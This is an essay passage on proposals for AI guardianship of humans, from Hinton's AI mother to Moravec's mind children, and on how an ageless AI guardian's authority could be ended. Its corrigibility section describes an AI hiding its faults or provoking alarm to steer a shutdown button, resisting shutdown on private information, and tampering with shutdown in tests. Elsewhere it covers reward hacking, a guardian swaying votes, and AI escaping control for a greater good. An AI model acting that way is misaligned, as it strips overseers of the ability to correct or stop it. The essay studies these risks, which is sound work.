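A baby influences what its mother attends to but has no authority over her. This may be enough for a baby, who has needs but no plans. But suppose a woman wants to leave a safe job to open a restaurant that will probably fail. If the AI mother responds to her distress but prevents her from leaving, she can still influence what the AI attends to, as a baby can with its mother, but she can no longer decide for herself whether to take the risk.

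The mother model also makes one short period of family life permanent. Babies normally become adults, and their mothers grow old. Hinton's example covers roughly the first year, when the child is most helpless and the mother is usually young and strong.

Hinton does leave some room for people to develop. One of his Toronto slides described an AI that would want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". A mother who wants her daughter to realise her potential would normally want her to leave home one day. If people's potential includes running their own lives, the slide might describe a guardian that gives up control.

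The words "rather limited" suggest otherwise. In Tenerife, Hinton warned that machines might understand things that human brains cannot, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. He also told Zhao that mothers want the best even for a disabled child "who's never going to be as smart as them". But many children without disabilities are never as smart as their mothers either, and by Locke's test they still come of age.

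Hinton has questioned whether greater intelligence should bring greater rights. At Starmus he said that humans believe they are more intelligent than chickens and therefore don't think chickens deserve rights. If intelligence should not determine who has rights, an AI mother's superior intelligence can't give her the right to run a competent adult's life.

The permanence of the instinct is another problem. Human mothers change as their children grow, often without planning to. A mother who rushes to a crying baby learns to let a six-year-old fall off a bicycle. If engineers gave an AI an instinct to protect people as though they were babies, Hinton's argument suggests that the AI would refuse to weaken it, because it would think people still needed that protection. The engineers would have to build letting go into the instinct from the start.

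### Care that makes someone independent

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, describes letting go as part of care. She says parents take a creature who "cannot make their own decisions" and turn them into one who can.

Gopnik agrees with Hinton about much of the biology. A mammal that feeds its young gives up calories it could have used itself, but mothers have evolved genes, nerves and hormones that lead them to put their babies first. These mechanisms evolved because they helped the young grow up and reproduce. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven. Humans in foraging societies take at least fifteen years, which gives them time to learn, but they too eventually support themselves.

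Gopnik thinks care doesn't always have to end in independence. A man caring for his wife with Alzheimer's disease cannot expect her to recover, and parents may look after a severely disabled child for life. Even then, she says, carers must balance responsibility for a person's welfare against respect for their autonomy. Hinton could use these cases to argue that an AI mother could care well for people who never caught up with her, but most adults, unlike the people in these cases, can manage without a carer.

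She also says grown children have a special responsibility for their elderly parents. An AI mother would never grow old and need its children's help, so it would lose nothing by leaving them helpless.

Another problem is the number of people involved. Gopnik warns that intense devotion to loved ones can bring indifference or even hostility to outsiders, and that such care is hard to extend beyond a village. If each person had their own AI mother, the mothers might fight for their own children's interests. If one AI looked after everyone, it would often have to choose between its children, and an instinct to put "the baby" first would give it no basis for choosing.

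### The published criticism

Much of the published criticism of Hinton concerns gender and biology. Boran calls the proposal sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. She also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal instincts depend on bodily chemistry that computers lack. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* draws on the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who has written that the idea of women as naturally selfless carers is fairly modern and that men developed it over decades.

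Gopnik's research partly supports these critics. Fathers, grandparents and unrelated carers who look after babies show bodily changes like those in mothers, and she thinks people come to love someone by caring for them. This weakens the claim that care is an instinct special to mothers, but Hinton could drop the word "maternal" and keep most of his proposal. Thagard's objection is harder to answer, since an AI that only imitates care might stop when its incentives changed.

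Other critics object to humans giving up control. The computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that AI needs simple built-in guardrails, including "submission to humans" and empathy, according to illuminem. Boran reports that the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Li's objection is close to the problem of growing up, because someone who always remains a baby has little agency.

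Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, comes closer still, although he discusses advanced AI in general rather than Hinton's proposal. He follows Gopnik in holding that a good carer supports the other person's developing independence rather than aiming at a fixed result. He also takes up the writer Brian Christian's warning that powerful AI might look after people in a way that makes them passive, as spoiling a child does. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had called a similar danger "enfeeblement", in which people forget how to maintain their own civilisation and become like passengers on a cruise ship.

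Rousse thinks that people could lose more than knowledge. In his view, caring about anything takes skills that need practice:

| Skill | How an AI mother could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Noticing what matters | She removes every difficulty before her ward meets it |
| Putting a concern into words | She writes his letters, so he never works out what he wanted to say |
| Committing to something uncertain | She always recommends the safest option |
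| Making and keeping promises | She arranges everything with other people's AI systems |

The examples in the second column adapt Rousse's points to Hinton's AI mother, and they hold even if she is kind. If she wrote a man's apology to his brother for him, he might be grateful for a beautifully worded letter and still be no better at apologising.

Rousse's argument would not trouble someone who thought only comfort mattered. It also doesn't establish how much help is too much, since people have long used secretaries and calculators without becoming as dependent as babies. It does identify particular skills that a kind guardian could stop its wards from developing. Flint wanted his AI to fade away as people became wiser, whereas Hinton has not described how his would.

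### Survival first

Hinton's best defence is that people have to survive before they can grow up. In Las Vegas he said, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI* gives a longer version, in which he says that becoming the AI's babies is "the only good outcome". Balogh records that he was a little more cautious in November 2025, when he said there might be other ways for people to coexist with a superintelligent AI that had its own intentions, but this was the only one he could see at present.

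This is a serious argument, because people must survive to have any chance of being freed from guardianship later. Hinton may say little about growing up because he regards it as a question for people who have already survived.

The strength of the argument depends on what would happen without the mother. Suppose a future in which people are free is worth 100, comfortable life under a permanent AI mother is worth 60, and extinction is worth 0. If refusing the mother brings a 90 per cent chance of extinction and otherwise leaves people free, refusal is worth 10. If the chance of extinction is 15 per cent, refusal is worth 85. The two choices are equal at 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the value of 60 applies only if the mother works as intended.

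In Toronto, Hinton said he "optimistically" put the risk of AI causing human extinction below 15 per cent. This does not settle the comparison, because it was his overall estimate, not his estimate for a superintelligence that did not care about people. He seems to think such a superintelligence would be much more dangerous.

The calculation also leaves out a mother who keeps people alive and then lets them run their own lives. If engineers could build her, people would have both survival and freedom, so the need to survive would be no reason to prefer a mother who never let go. Goertzel's nanny is at least an attempt to protect people now and give up power later, although in his proposal that power goes to another AI.

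Hinton could answer that the danger never goes away. He said in Toronto that only caring AI systems would protect people from rogue ones, and people would need that protection as long as anyone could build a rogue AI. This may be a good reason for the AI mother to stay. But a police force can protect a woman from burglars without deciding where she works or how she uses her savings, and an AI mother could in principle protect adults in the same limited way. However, an AI strong enough to defeat every rogue superintelligence could also take back any power it had given up.

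## Humanity as the ageing parent, AI as the grown child

Hinton cast AI as the mother, but it may make more sense to call it the child, because people made it, trained it and held power over it first. If it outgrows them and then looks after them, it does what a grown daughter does for her frail mother. On this view, an AI guardian and its wards have already changed places, and anyone who complains that they never do is overlooking the time when people were in charge.

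### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known version of the parent-child comparison in *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that machines still needed "the parental care and hovering attention of any newborn", but that within a century they would become as complex as people and then go beyond them. Humanity would end up "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) proposed a pension for the human parents. He expected robots to take over nearly all work, so that money would pile up with the owners of robot companies and hardly anyone else could buy what the robots made. Voters would therefore tax the companies and pay the money out through social security, gradually lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Moravec chose the word "pension" because he saw the arrangement as the "long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model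 human race".

In this version, the retired parents legally stay in charge. Only humans can vote, and Moravec had few qualms about keeping far more intelligent machines in bondage, since engineers could build them to enjoy it. Robot companies would have laws built into their software, and the law-abiding ones would join forces against any that went wrong. Yet he expected companies competing for customers to study human psychology in detail and steer people with small cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Voting gives people little control if companies can change what those people want.

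By the time of *Robot* (1998), Moravec described the retirement as temporary. In his synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he writes that people can probably arrange to live comfortably "before we fade away". Just as some children can be persuaded to care for elderly parents, people could create "tame" superintelligences to support them "for a while". In his view, though, the future belongs to "wild" ones beyond human control, and people should give their machine descendants every advantage and bow out when they can no longer contribute. According to The Futurist (1999), he also muses in the book that robots might leave people in the position of pets or animals in a nature reserve.

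He told *Wired* in 1995, according to a collection of predictions at Elon University, that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. But the adults in each generation do die, and human life continues because their children are human. It would not continue if the only next generation were machines.

Moravec also thought people could join their machine children by transferring their minds into computers. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker*, wondered whether someone who cannot die is still human. If not, people would make themselves extinct by becoming immortal. The transfer would also do nothing for people who chose to remain as they were. Under Moravec's 1993 rules, anyone who became a robot had to give up the vote and the pension and leave Earth, so only unchanged humans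 would still draw the pension.

It is unclear why the machines would look after anyone. According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would probably take good care of people for at least as long as they needed people to maintain and reproduce them. That reason disappears once machines can repair and build themselves. Foresight Institute's *mind children* quotes Michael Anissimov's objection that many possible AIs would have no motive to care about people, even people who had reached out to them. Human children usually grow attached to whoever raises them, but an AI might do so only if its makers had managed to build it that way.

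### Raising a carer

In the *Dædalus* essay *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian (2025) reaches a similar idea by looking at how engineers train AI. In reinforcement learning, they give a program a score to maximise, and it often finds a loophole. One program meant to win a boat race left the course and kept circling a harbour, collecting points. Christian notes that children do this too. An economist paid his daughter a dollar whenever she helped her little brother use the toilet, and she started force-feeding him water.

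People who set an AI's rewards are in the parents' position. In a later method, inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches what a person does, infers what they want and adopts that goal. Christian imagines such a machine helping an old person to stand up or get to the bathroom. Many chatbots now learn from people's choices between two answers, which works even for tasks that nobody can demonstrate. Christian thinks these methods bring AI closer to caring for people, because a carer takes on the goals of someone less able, though he thinks much is still missing.

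In Rousse's reading of Christian's essay, training an AI resembles raising a child because both aim to produce an independent agent, and the roles may later reverse, with the AI caring for us once it is more capable than we are. Christian does not state the reversal so directly, but he does say that true care must help people look after one another and "no longer need care". He accepts that care late in life cannot have exactly this purpose, although the carer still prepares the person for an experience of their own, even if that experience is death.

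This exception could make the aged-parent picture dangerous. A guardian that treated people as aged parents would expect them to decline and might see little point in teaching them to manage without it, whereas one that treated them as children would at least expect them to grow up. But humanity is not old in this sense, because new people keep being born with their whole lives ahead of them.

Christian also asks what could justify a carer in refusing what someone wants, and suggests four possible reasons, mostly with children in mind. The table applies them to a small boy and his grandmother.

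| Possible reason for refusing | A boy of four | His grandmother, who is 84 and of sound mind |
|---|---|---|
| The carer wants something different for them | His mother can stop him putting a fork in a socket | Her daughter may want her to move to a safer flat, but she can stay where she is |
| Their future self will be grateful | At thirty he may be glad that his mother limited his sweets | She has fewer years left to be glad in, and knows better what she will regret |
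| Their more important goals conflict with a passing wish | He cannot yet weigh one goal against another | She can, and her daughter can only remind her of them |
| It would be good for them, whatever they want | His parents can make him take his medicine | Her doctor can recommend an operation, but she can refuse it |

All four reasons are weaker for the grandmother. Someone who defends an AI guardian by calling people its aged parents therefore gives up the best arguments for overruling them. The guardian's devotion does not make up for this. Rousse points out that even drug cartels care about their work, and says ethical care also requires accountability, reciprocity, and respect for people's autonomy.

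### Parent or child?

Some people who see AI as the parent reject the image of AI as humanity's child. They think it encourages successionism, the view that AI is humanity's natural replacement, because children succeed their parents. They think humanity's successor should be a flourishing humanity. AI would be the parent that helps it mature, letting people make their own mistakes and giving them more control over time.

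Their complaint is fair to Moravec, who did expect machines to replace people, and the attitude they dislike persists. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party for which one guest paraphrased the host as telling AI researchers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. He said people could upload their minds instead.

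Calling AI a child doesn't have to mean that it replaces anyone, because most grown children share decades of adult life with their parents. Casting AI as the parent has a drawback too, since it treats competent adults as though they were still children.

The fact that humans made AI does not settle how the two should treat each other. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* describes a future in which machine children treat people as parents who are "old where they are new" and flawed, while the machines can perfect themselves. In that future, any surviving humans might live in something like a zoo.

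### Letting the child go

If AI is a child, people may have to give up control over it. Kevin Kelly likes Moravec's image for this reason. On his website The Technium, he says parents train their children for "the inevitable letting go" and would be cruel never to give up control of them.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) proposes "autonomy-supporting parenting" for AI that might one day think and act for itself. Developers would start with strong guidance and gradually let the AI make more decisions, beginning in limited areas. They would include the AI's preferences in its training, negotiate its guiding principles with it, and discuss shutdowns with it instead of just announcing them. The AI would gain influence as it showed it was cooperative.

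Mossakowski and Grass admit that this carries considerable risks. They think permanent control is riskier, because a sufficiently advanced AI would probably rebel. They predict that AI raised their way would deceive people less and cope better with situations its training did not cover, but accept that researchers still have to test these predictions.

Even if they are right, a mother who gives up authority over her daughter gives her the right to run her own life, not her mother's. By the same reasoning, an AI that had grown up would be free of human control but would have no right to control humans.

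An AI strong enough to escape human control might also be strong enough to take control of people. Mossakowski and Grass hope that human creativity and unpredictability will give such systems a reason to "continue to grant us personal rights". A grandmother keeps her rights whether or not her family finds her interesting, and she can go to court if they ignore those rights.

Mossakowski and Grass want each side to aim for what is best for the other. For this to work, each side must know what the other wants and believe that the other is trying to help. Each must also be able to detect betrayal and penalize it. They concede that AI development currently meets none of these conditions.

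### What happens in families

A writer for KQED, a public broadcaster in California, describes how four siblings spent hundreds of hours helping their ageing parents. They managed bills and tax forms, advised them on difficult decisions and protected them from scammers. Such help does not give children general authority over their parents. To make decisions for a parent, a child usually needs either permission the parent gave while still of sound mind or a court's finding that the parent can no longer decide.

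England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise choice is not enough to show otherwise. As with Locke's test for coming of age, someone else's greater ability doesn't matter, as long as the person can understand and weigh the relevant information.

Most adults would pass this test however capable AI became, because AI progress does not damage anyone's mind. They might fail it later if the guardian let them grow helpless. They would then need a court the guardian did not control to decide whether they had really lost the ability.

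In an ordinary family, the parents raised the child and held authority over it before the roles reversed. Humanity as a whole meets this condition, since people currently control AI and have written most of what it learns from. Most individuals do not. A few companies do nearly all the raising, and a farmer who has never used a chatbot has had no authority over one. Someone born under the guardian in 2150 would be its ward for her whole life. Justifying its authority over her on the grounds that humanity once raised it would be like telling a girl that an ageless uncle may rule her because her great-grandmother helped raise him.

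An aged parent depends on a child only until the parent dies. A woman might have authority over her son for eighteen years and depend on him for her last five. Humanity's dependence on AI could continue for generations, because each person's children would be dependent too. If people controlled AI for fifty years and it then looked after them for a thousand, they would be dependent for twenty times as long as they had been in control. In Moravec's later version, humanity's dependence ends only because humanity fades away.

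Human carers also grow old. The four siblings have five children between them, so each will have an average of 1.25 children to rely on, whereas their parents had two each. The American Conservative quotes the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender, who wrote that belonging to a family largely means burdening one another. He hoped to teach his children this by being a burden to them when he was dying.

Human carers have a selfish reason to want frail people treated well, because they may become frail themselves. An ageless AI would lack that reason, but if it expected a stronger AI to replace it, it might want the strong to look after the weak because it would soon be weak itself. However, it might protect itself more reliably by making sure nobody built a stronger AI.

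### Duties without a right to rule

The reversed picture gives some support to the idea that AI would owe people care. *Robots* (2022) argues that if people create living machines, they will be responsible for them, and the machines will have responsibilities to their creators in return. If an AI can have duties at all, being made and raised by people could be one source of them.

This support has limits. Like a human child, an AI did not ask to be made, and it might owe little to people who had exploited it. It would also have more reason to care for the people who raised it than for those born centuries later. Its duties to later generations would require another basis, such as their needs.

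Caring for people might also mean leaving some of the care to them. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) argues that it is unethical to try to replace real social contact with robots when looking after old people. For example, an AI could arrange transport for a woman to visit her father instead of keeping him company in her place.

None of these duties includes a right to give orders, just as Singapore's law gives no such right to children who support their parents. A daughter who wants to sell her father's house against his wishes has to convince someone else that he can no longer make the decision and that the sale is in his interests. An AI that wanted to overrule competent adults would have to show at least as much, and being their grown child would not help it do so.

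## Ending the authority of a guardian that does not age

An AI would have no right to overrule competent adults, whether people thought of it as their mother or their child, but it might rule them anyway. A human guardian who did that would eventually die. People would need another way to end the authority of a guardian that doesn't age, and there are at least six candidates.

| Substitute | What it would replace | Who would have to enforce it |
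|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The parent's death, which comes whether or not anyone is ready | Anyone able to remove a guardian that overstays |
| Power of dismissal | The grown child's freedom to leave home, with courts to back it | The wards, if the guardian obeys them |
| Handover when people are ready | The child's coming of age | Whoever judges readiness |
| Rotation among several guardians | The turnover of generations, but only among the guardians | The other guardians |
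| Dependence on human consent or resources | The parent's decline and need for help | Whoever controls what the guardian needs |
| Enhancing humans | The child's growth to the parent's level | The enhanced humans |

Writing such rules is easy. Enforcing them is hard, because the guardian would be more capable than the people trying to make it leave.

### Rost's six tests

Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, examines this difficulty in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited official job, such as watching for threats to human survival. National and local governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, its authority must be renewed periodically, and it is trying to do its job. This arrangement is much milder than what Goertzel or Hinton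 proposed, and it formally includes a fixed term and a power of dismissal. Rost tests it on six dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, make it explain itself and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
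| Non-domination | Can people contest its decisions well enough to stop it interfering at will? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't cope? | Fails, but better design might repair it |
| Resilience | Could the rest of government carry on if it broke down? | Fails, but better design might repair it |

The four outright failures persist no matter how engineers build the system. Subsidiarity fails because governments would keep handing the AI tasks it does better, and every crisis would give it a reason to go beyond its job. Courts could perhaps enforce the limits. Resilience fails because everyone relies on a single system. Using several AIs that check one another might fix this.

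Rost thinks nobody yet has a theory that could repair the other two, legitimacy and Pettit's standard of non-domination. On the view Rost takes from the philosopher John Rawls, legitimacy requires reasons that citizens can assess. Better tools could reveal hidden reasoning, but they would not help if the AI's advantage came from steps no human mind can follow. People can reform a human institution that dominates them, or replace its officials, but such reforms would not close a gap in ability between people and an AI.

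In human institutions, these checks mostly work separately. Few people can follow a central bank's reasoning, but its governor still has to answer legislators' questions, and politicians can appoint someone else. Yet following the reasoning, judging the answers and knowing when to appoint someone else all require overseers who can evaluate the work. Overseers cannot evaluate a superintelligent AI's work, so legitimacy, accountability and non-domination weaken together. If three separate checks each catch 80 per cent of abuses, fewer than one abuse in a hundred gets past all three, compared with one in five if they all miss the same abuses.

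Rost argues that a ruler nobody can understand would not automatically fail tests drawn from democratic theory, because those tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That is fair, but it doesn't prove that rulers and ruled must be roughly equal in ability. A father's authority over his toddler is legitimate even though she can't assess his reasons. However, a doctor, an aunt or a judge can assess them for her, because they are about as capable as he is. A superintelligent guardian's wards would have nobody that capable to assess its reasons for them, except perhaps another AI.

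### A fixed term

A fixed term is useful because, like death, it ends the guardian's authority whether or not the guardian wants to leave. Rost's example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused.

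The time limit on Roman dictators stopped working when dictators had armies that nobody in Rome could match. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, though he later resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, and a group of senators killed him that March. People could not remove a guardian that way if it had copies in several places.

A short term is safer than a long one such as Goertzel's 200 years, because people would practise removing the guardian while they still remembered how to live without it. A short term would also suit what engineers can check. Nayebi proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no general method can tell whether any given AI that someone has tampered with will ever misbehave, but checking its behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

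The default matters too, because an evenly divided public would end a guardianship that lapses unless a majority votes to renew it, but would keep one that continues unless a majority votes to end it. But a lapse takes away only the guardian's legal authority. If the guardian still ran the power stations and the police, it would have to hand them over, and perhaps nobody could force it to.

### Dismissal and corrigibility

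If wards had the power to dismiss their guardian, no date would have to be set in advance for its authority to end. Under *Saunders v Vautier*, adult beneficiaries of an English trust can end it if they all agree. Billions of wards would never all agree, so they would have to decide by majority vote, and the guardian could influence the result. If 55 per cent wanted to dismiss it, it could stay in place by changing the minds of about one voter in twenty.

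The guardian would also have to obey the vote. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown even though its goals give it reasons to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an AI that would let its programmers alter it or turn it off, not deceive or manipulate them, repair or report broken safety measures, and build only AIs that were also corrigible.

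Ending an AI guardian's authority is difficult because an AI with almost any goal can achieve more of it by staying on. One possible fix is to reward the AI for shutting down when someone presses a button, but Soares and colleagues prove that a reward of the wrong size backfires. Suppose that running normally is worth 100 to the AI and that there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. The AI can hide its faults, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, or cause alarm, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either trick takes effort, which reduces the value of running to 95. The table gives the AI's expected score for each choice.

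| Reward for shutting down | Does neither | Hides its faults | Causes alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | **89.5** | 45.5 |
| 160 | 130 | 101.5 | **153.5** |
| 100 | **100** | 95.5 | 99.5 |

With these invented numbers, the AI leaves the button alone only if the reward is between about 89 and 101, which is close to the value of running. Even if the reward exactly equals that value, the AI has no reason to repair a broken button, because it doesn't care whether anyone can press it. None of the designs that Soares and his colleagues examined met all their requirements.

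*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept changes. In the off-switch game, a 2017 mathematical model, an AI tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It lets the person switch it off because it can learn something about what they want from the decision. But *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later result that private information can make even a well-meaning AI resist being switched off. A guardian would often have such information. If it could see an epidemic coming and its wards couldn't, it might expect them to switch it off by mistake.

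Nayebi claims to give the first complete solution to the off-switch game. The AI has five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. Success at the task can never outweigh the other goals, so the AI waits for permission. The proof that people benefit assumes that they always switch the AI off when its plan looks worse than shutdown, and that shutting it down does no harm. Nayebi says the method is not ready for today's language models.

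*The Veto Variable* (September 2026) describes building an AI that stays indifferent to correction as a still unsolved problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes another unsolved problem, building an AI that defers to legitimate authority without following malicious orders. In tests, some current models have tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task (*ShutdownMod*, 2026), although Thorstad considers the evidence limited in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

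Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as many researchers believe. When his dog finds something disgusting on a walk, it wants to eat it but drops it when told to. An AI that cared about people's wishes might similarly treat a request to shut down as a reason to do so. Rost suggests that a very capable AI might choose to accept correction because it governs better when people trust it, but that reason would last only as long as the AI needed their trust.

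Even a full solution might not let the wards dismiss their guardian. The AI that Soares and his colleagues describe accepts correction from its programmers. Anthropic asks its Claude models not to undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development", which leaves room for a different rule later. If a guardian obeyed only its developer, a farmer who wanted to dismiss it would have to persuade the company.

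### Handover when people are ready

Handing over authority when people are ready most resembles how children gain independence, but somebody has to judge whether they are ready. States that ran trust territories could delay independence by calling the people there unprepared, until the UN General Assembly rejected that excuse in resolution 1514. A superintelligent guardian could make the same excuse with less supervision.

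People could judge their own readiness. This is easier than judging the guardian, because humans have long experience of how well other people run hospitals and courts. They could also proceed in stages. The guardian might hand over one region's hospitals for two years while people elsewhere watched the results. People would have to judge those results by a human standard. If mistakes killed one patient in a thousand under the guardian and five in a thousand under human doctors, people would never look ready by the guardian's standard, even if their hospitals were as good as any that humans had ever run.

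Rost expects crises to expand an AI's job, and they could also reverse a handover. After one bad epidemic in the trial region, the guardian might take back the hospitals with most people's approval. A rule against taking power back would help only if somebody could enforce it.

### Several guardians

If several AIs took turns as guardian, the ones out of office could enforce the end of each term, since they would be about as capable as the one in power. For example, five AIs might each rule for two years, and the other four would remove any that overstayed. Rost's analysis suggests that any workable proposal would need several AIs checking one another.

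The guardians might fight, with people caught between them. They might also agree that none of them needed to leave. If they came from the same developer, they could share a flaw that none would notice in the others. Rotation alone would also keep people under guardianship. People would gain some power if they could choose the next guardian, as voters choose between parties, especially if they could also choose to have no guardian.

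### Successor models

AI systems already have successors, which arrive quickly. GitHub (2026), a platform for programmers, announced in July 2026 that its coding assistant would drop Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on 1 September, and suggested Claude Opus 5 as one alternative. *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list from the hosting company T-Systems, already shows Opus 5.5 replacing Opus 5 on its service on 30 November. A developer may keep its own models running longer than other services do. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and its *Model deprecations* lists the model's retirement date as 22 January 2027, about fourteen months later.

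A model's retirement is easier to reverse than a person's death. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so Anthropic could run an old model again. The company also interviews models about their retirement and records their preferences, but does not promise to act on them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

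In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through Anthropic's full deprecation process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to the model and that it has a newsletter because it asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every later model.

When a company decides to retire an AI model, its customers get the next model and do not take over the old one's role. If guardians lasted fourteen months each, a woman who lived to eighty would have almost seventy of them and would still be a ward under the last. Frequent replacement could still help her, because people could decide at each changeover not to start another guardian, but only if the outgoing guardian did not control the changeover.

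### Keeping the guardian dependent

Ageing parents come to need help, which gives their children some influence over them. People could try to gain similar influence over the guardian by keeping control of something it needed, such as electricity, new computer chips or a code to approve its biggest decisions.

English kings generally needed Parliament's consent for new taxes, so they had a reason to keep calling Parliaments. But Charles I found money elsewhere and ruled without one for eleven years from 1629. He called Parliament again in 1640, when he needed to pay for a war with Scotland. A superintelligent guardian would probably be better than Charles at finding other ways to get what it needed.

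People might also depend on the guardian more than it depended on them. If it ran the hospitals and the water supply, cutting off its electricity would hurt them first. Soares and his colleagues noted that defining a safe shutdown is itself a difficult problem, and Nayebi's proof that people benefit assumes that shutdown is harmless. For the threat to shut the guardian down to be believable, people would have to keep practising work that it did better. The US Naval Academy similarly brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, in case satellite navigation failed.

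Whoever controlled the electricity or the codes would also gain power over everyone else. It would be safer to share the codes among a thousand randomly chosen people, and require a majority to approve each decision, than to give them to one ministry. The guardian would also have more people to persuade.

### Enhancing humans

Brain implants, genetic changes or other technology might one day make people capable enough to take over the guardian's work. None of the other five substitutes would close the gap in ability that causes so much trouble in Rost's analysis, or let wards reach the guardian's position.

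People could take a long time to catch up with the guardian. Nobody has yet defined a unit for comparing their capabilities, but suppose the guardian starts out 100 times as capable as people, and people improve by 5 per cent a year. They catch up after about 94 years if the guardian stays the same and about 240 years if it improves by 3 per cent a year. If it also improves by 5 per cent, they never do. The guardian could stop the research at any time before people catch up.

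The first people to catch up might also become guardians of everyone else. A woman who refused an implant would then be a ward of her enhanced neighbours. By Locke's test she should not need an implant to be free, because she can already run her own life.

### If the guardian governs well

Someone could object that forcing out a good guardian would be reckless, because when its term expired it might be halfway through containing an epidemic, or be the only thing protecting people from a rogue AI.

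Thorstad makes a related complaint about a method that trains AI to have no preference about how long it runs. Researchers tested the method in simple games where an AI collects coins. The trained AI chooses at random between a short game and a long one, even if it could collect far more coins in the long one. A guardian trained this way would ignore the extra good it could do by staying.

Nayebi also proves that accepting shutdown and doing good are logically independent, so an AI that accepts shutdown can still do harm, and one that resists it can still benefit people. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution*, one participant asks whether developers should aim for a corrigible AI or a virtuous one. Hinton's AI mother would be the virtuous kind. The participant reports a worry that an AI with long-term goals might decide to escape human control for the greater good.

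Rost regards good results as the strongest argument for rule by AI, but answers that people would need an independent way to judge those results. The guardian would understand better than anyone which measurements mattered, and could influence them. This objection goes too far for simple matters, since parents know whether their children are dying. It is more convincing for comparisons, because people born under the guardian could see that they were healthy but would find it hard to tell how their lives would have gone if humans had governed themselves.

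The case for letting a good guardian stay counts most heavily against a fixed term, which removes good and bad guardians alike. Wards who can dismiss their guardian can keep one they are happy with. Dismissing a good guardian may also be easier to undo than keeping a bad one. People may be able to bring back a good guardian if someone has saved its weights, whereas a bad guardian could use its extra time to make itself impossible to dismiss. But if a rogue AI could attack while there was no guardian, people would need other protection in place before they voted.

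The guardian's authority can also end for one person and continue for others. A sudden exit would be most dangerous for people who cannot manage alone, such as the disabled adults whose parents worried about dying before them. The guardian could give up authority over a competent woman and keep looking after her severely disabled brother, as long as someone independent reviewed his care.
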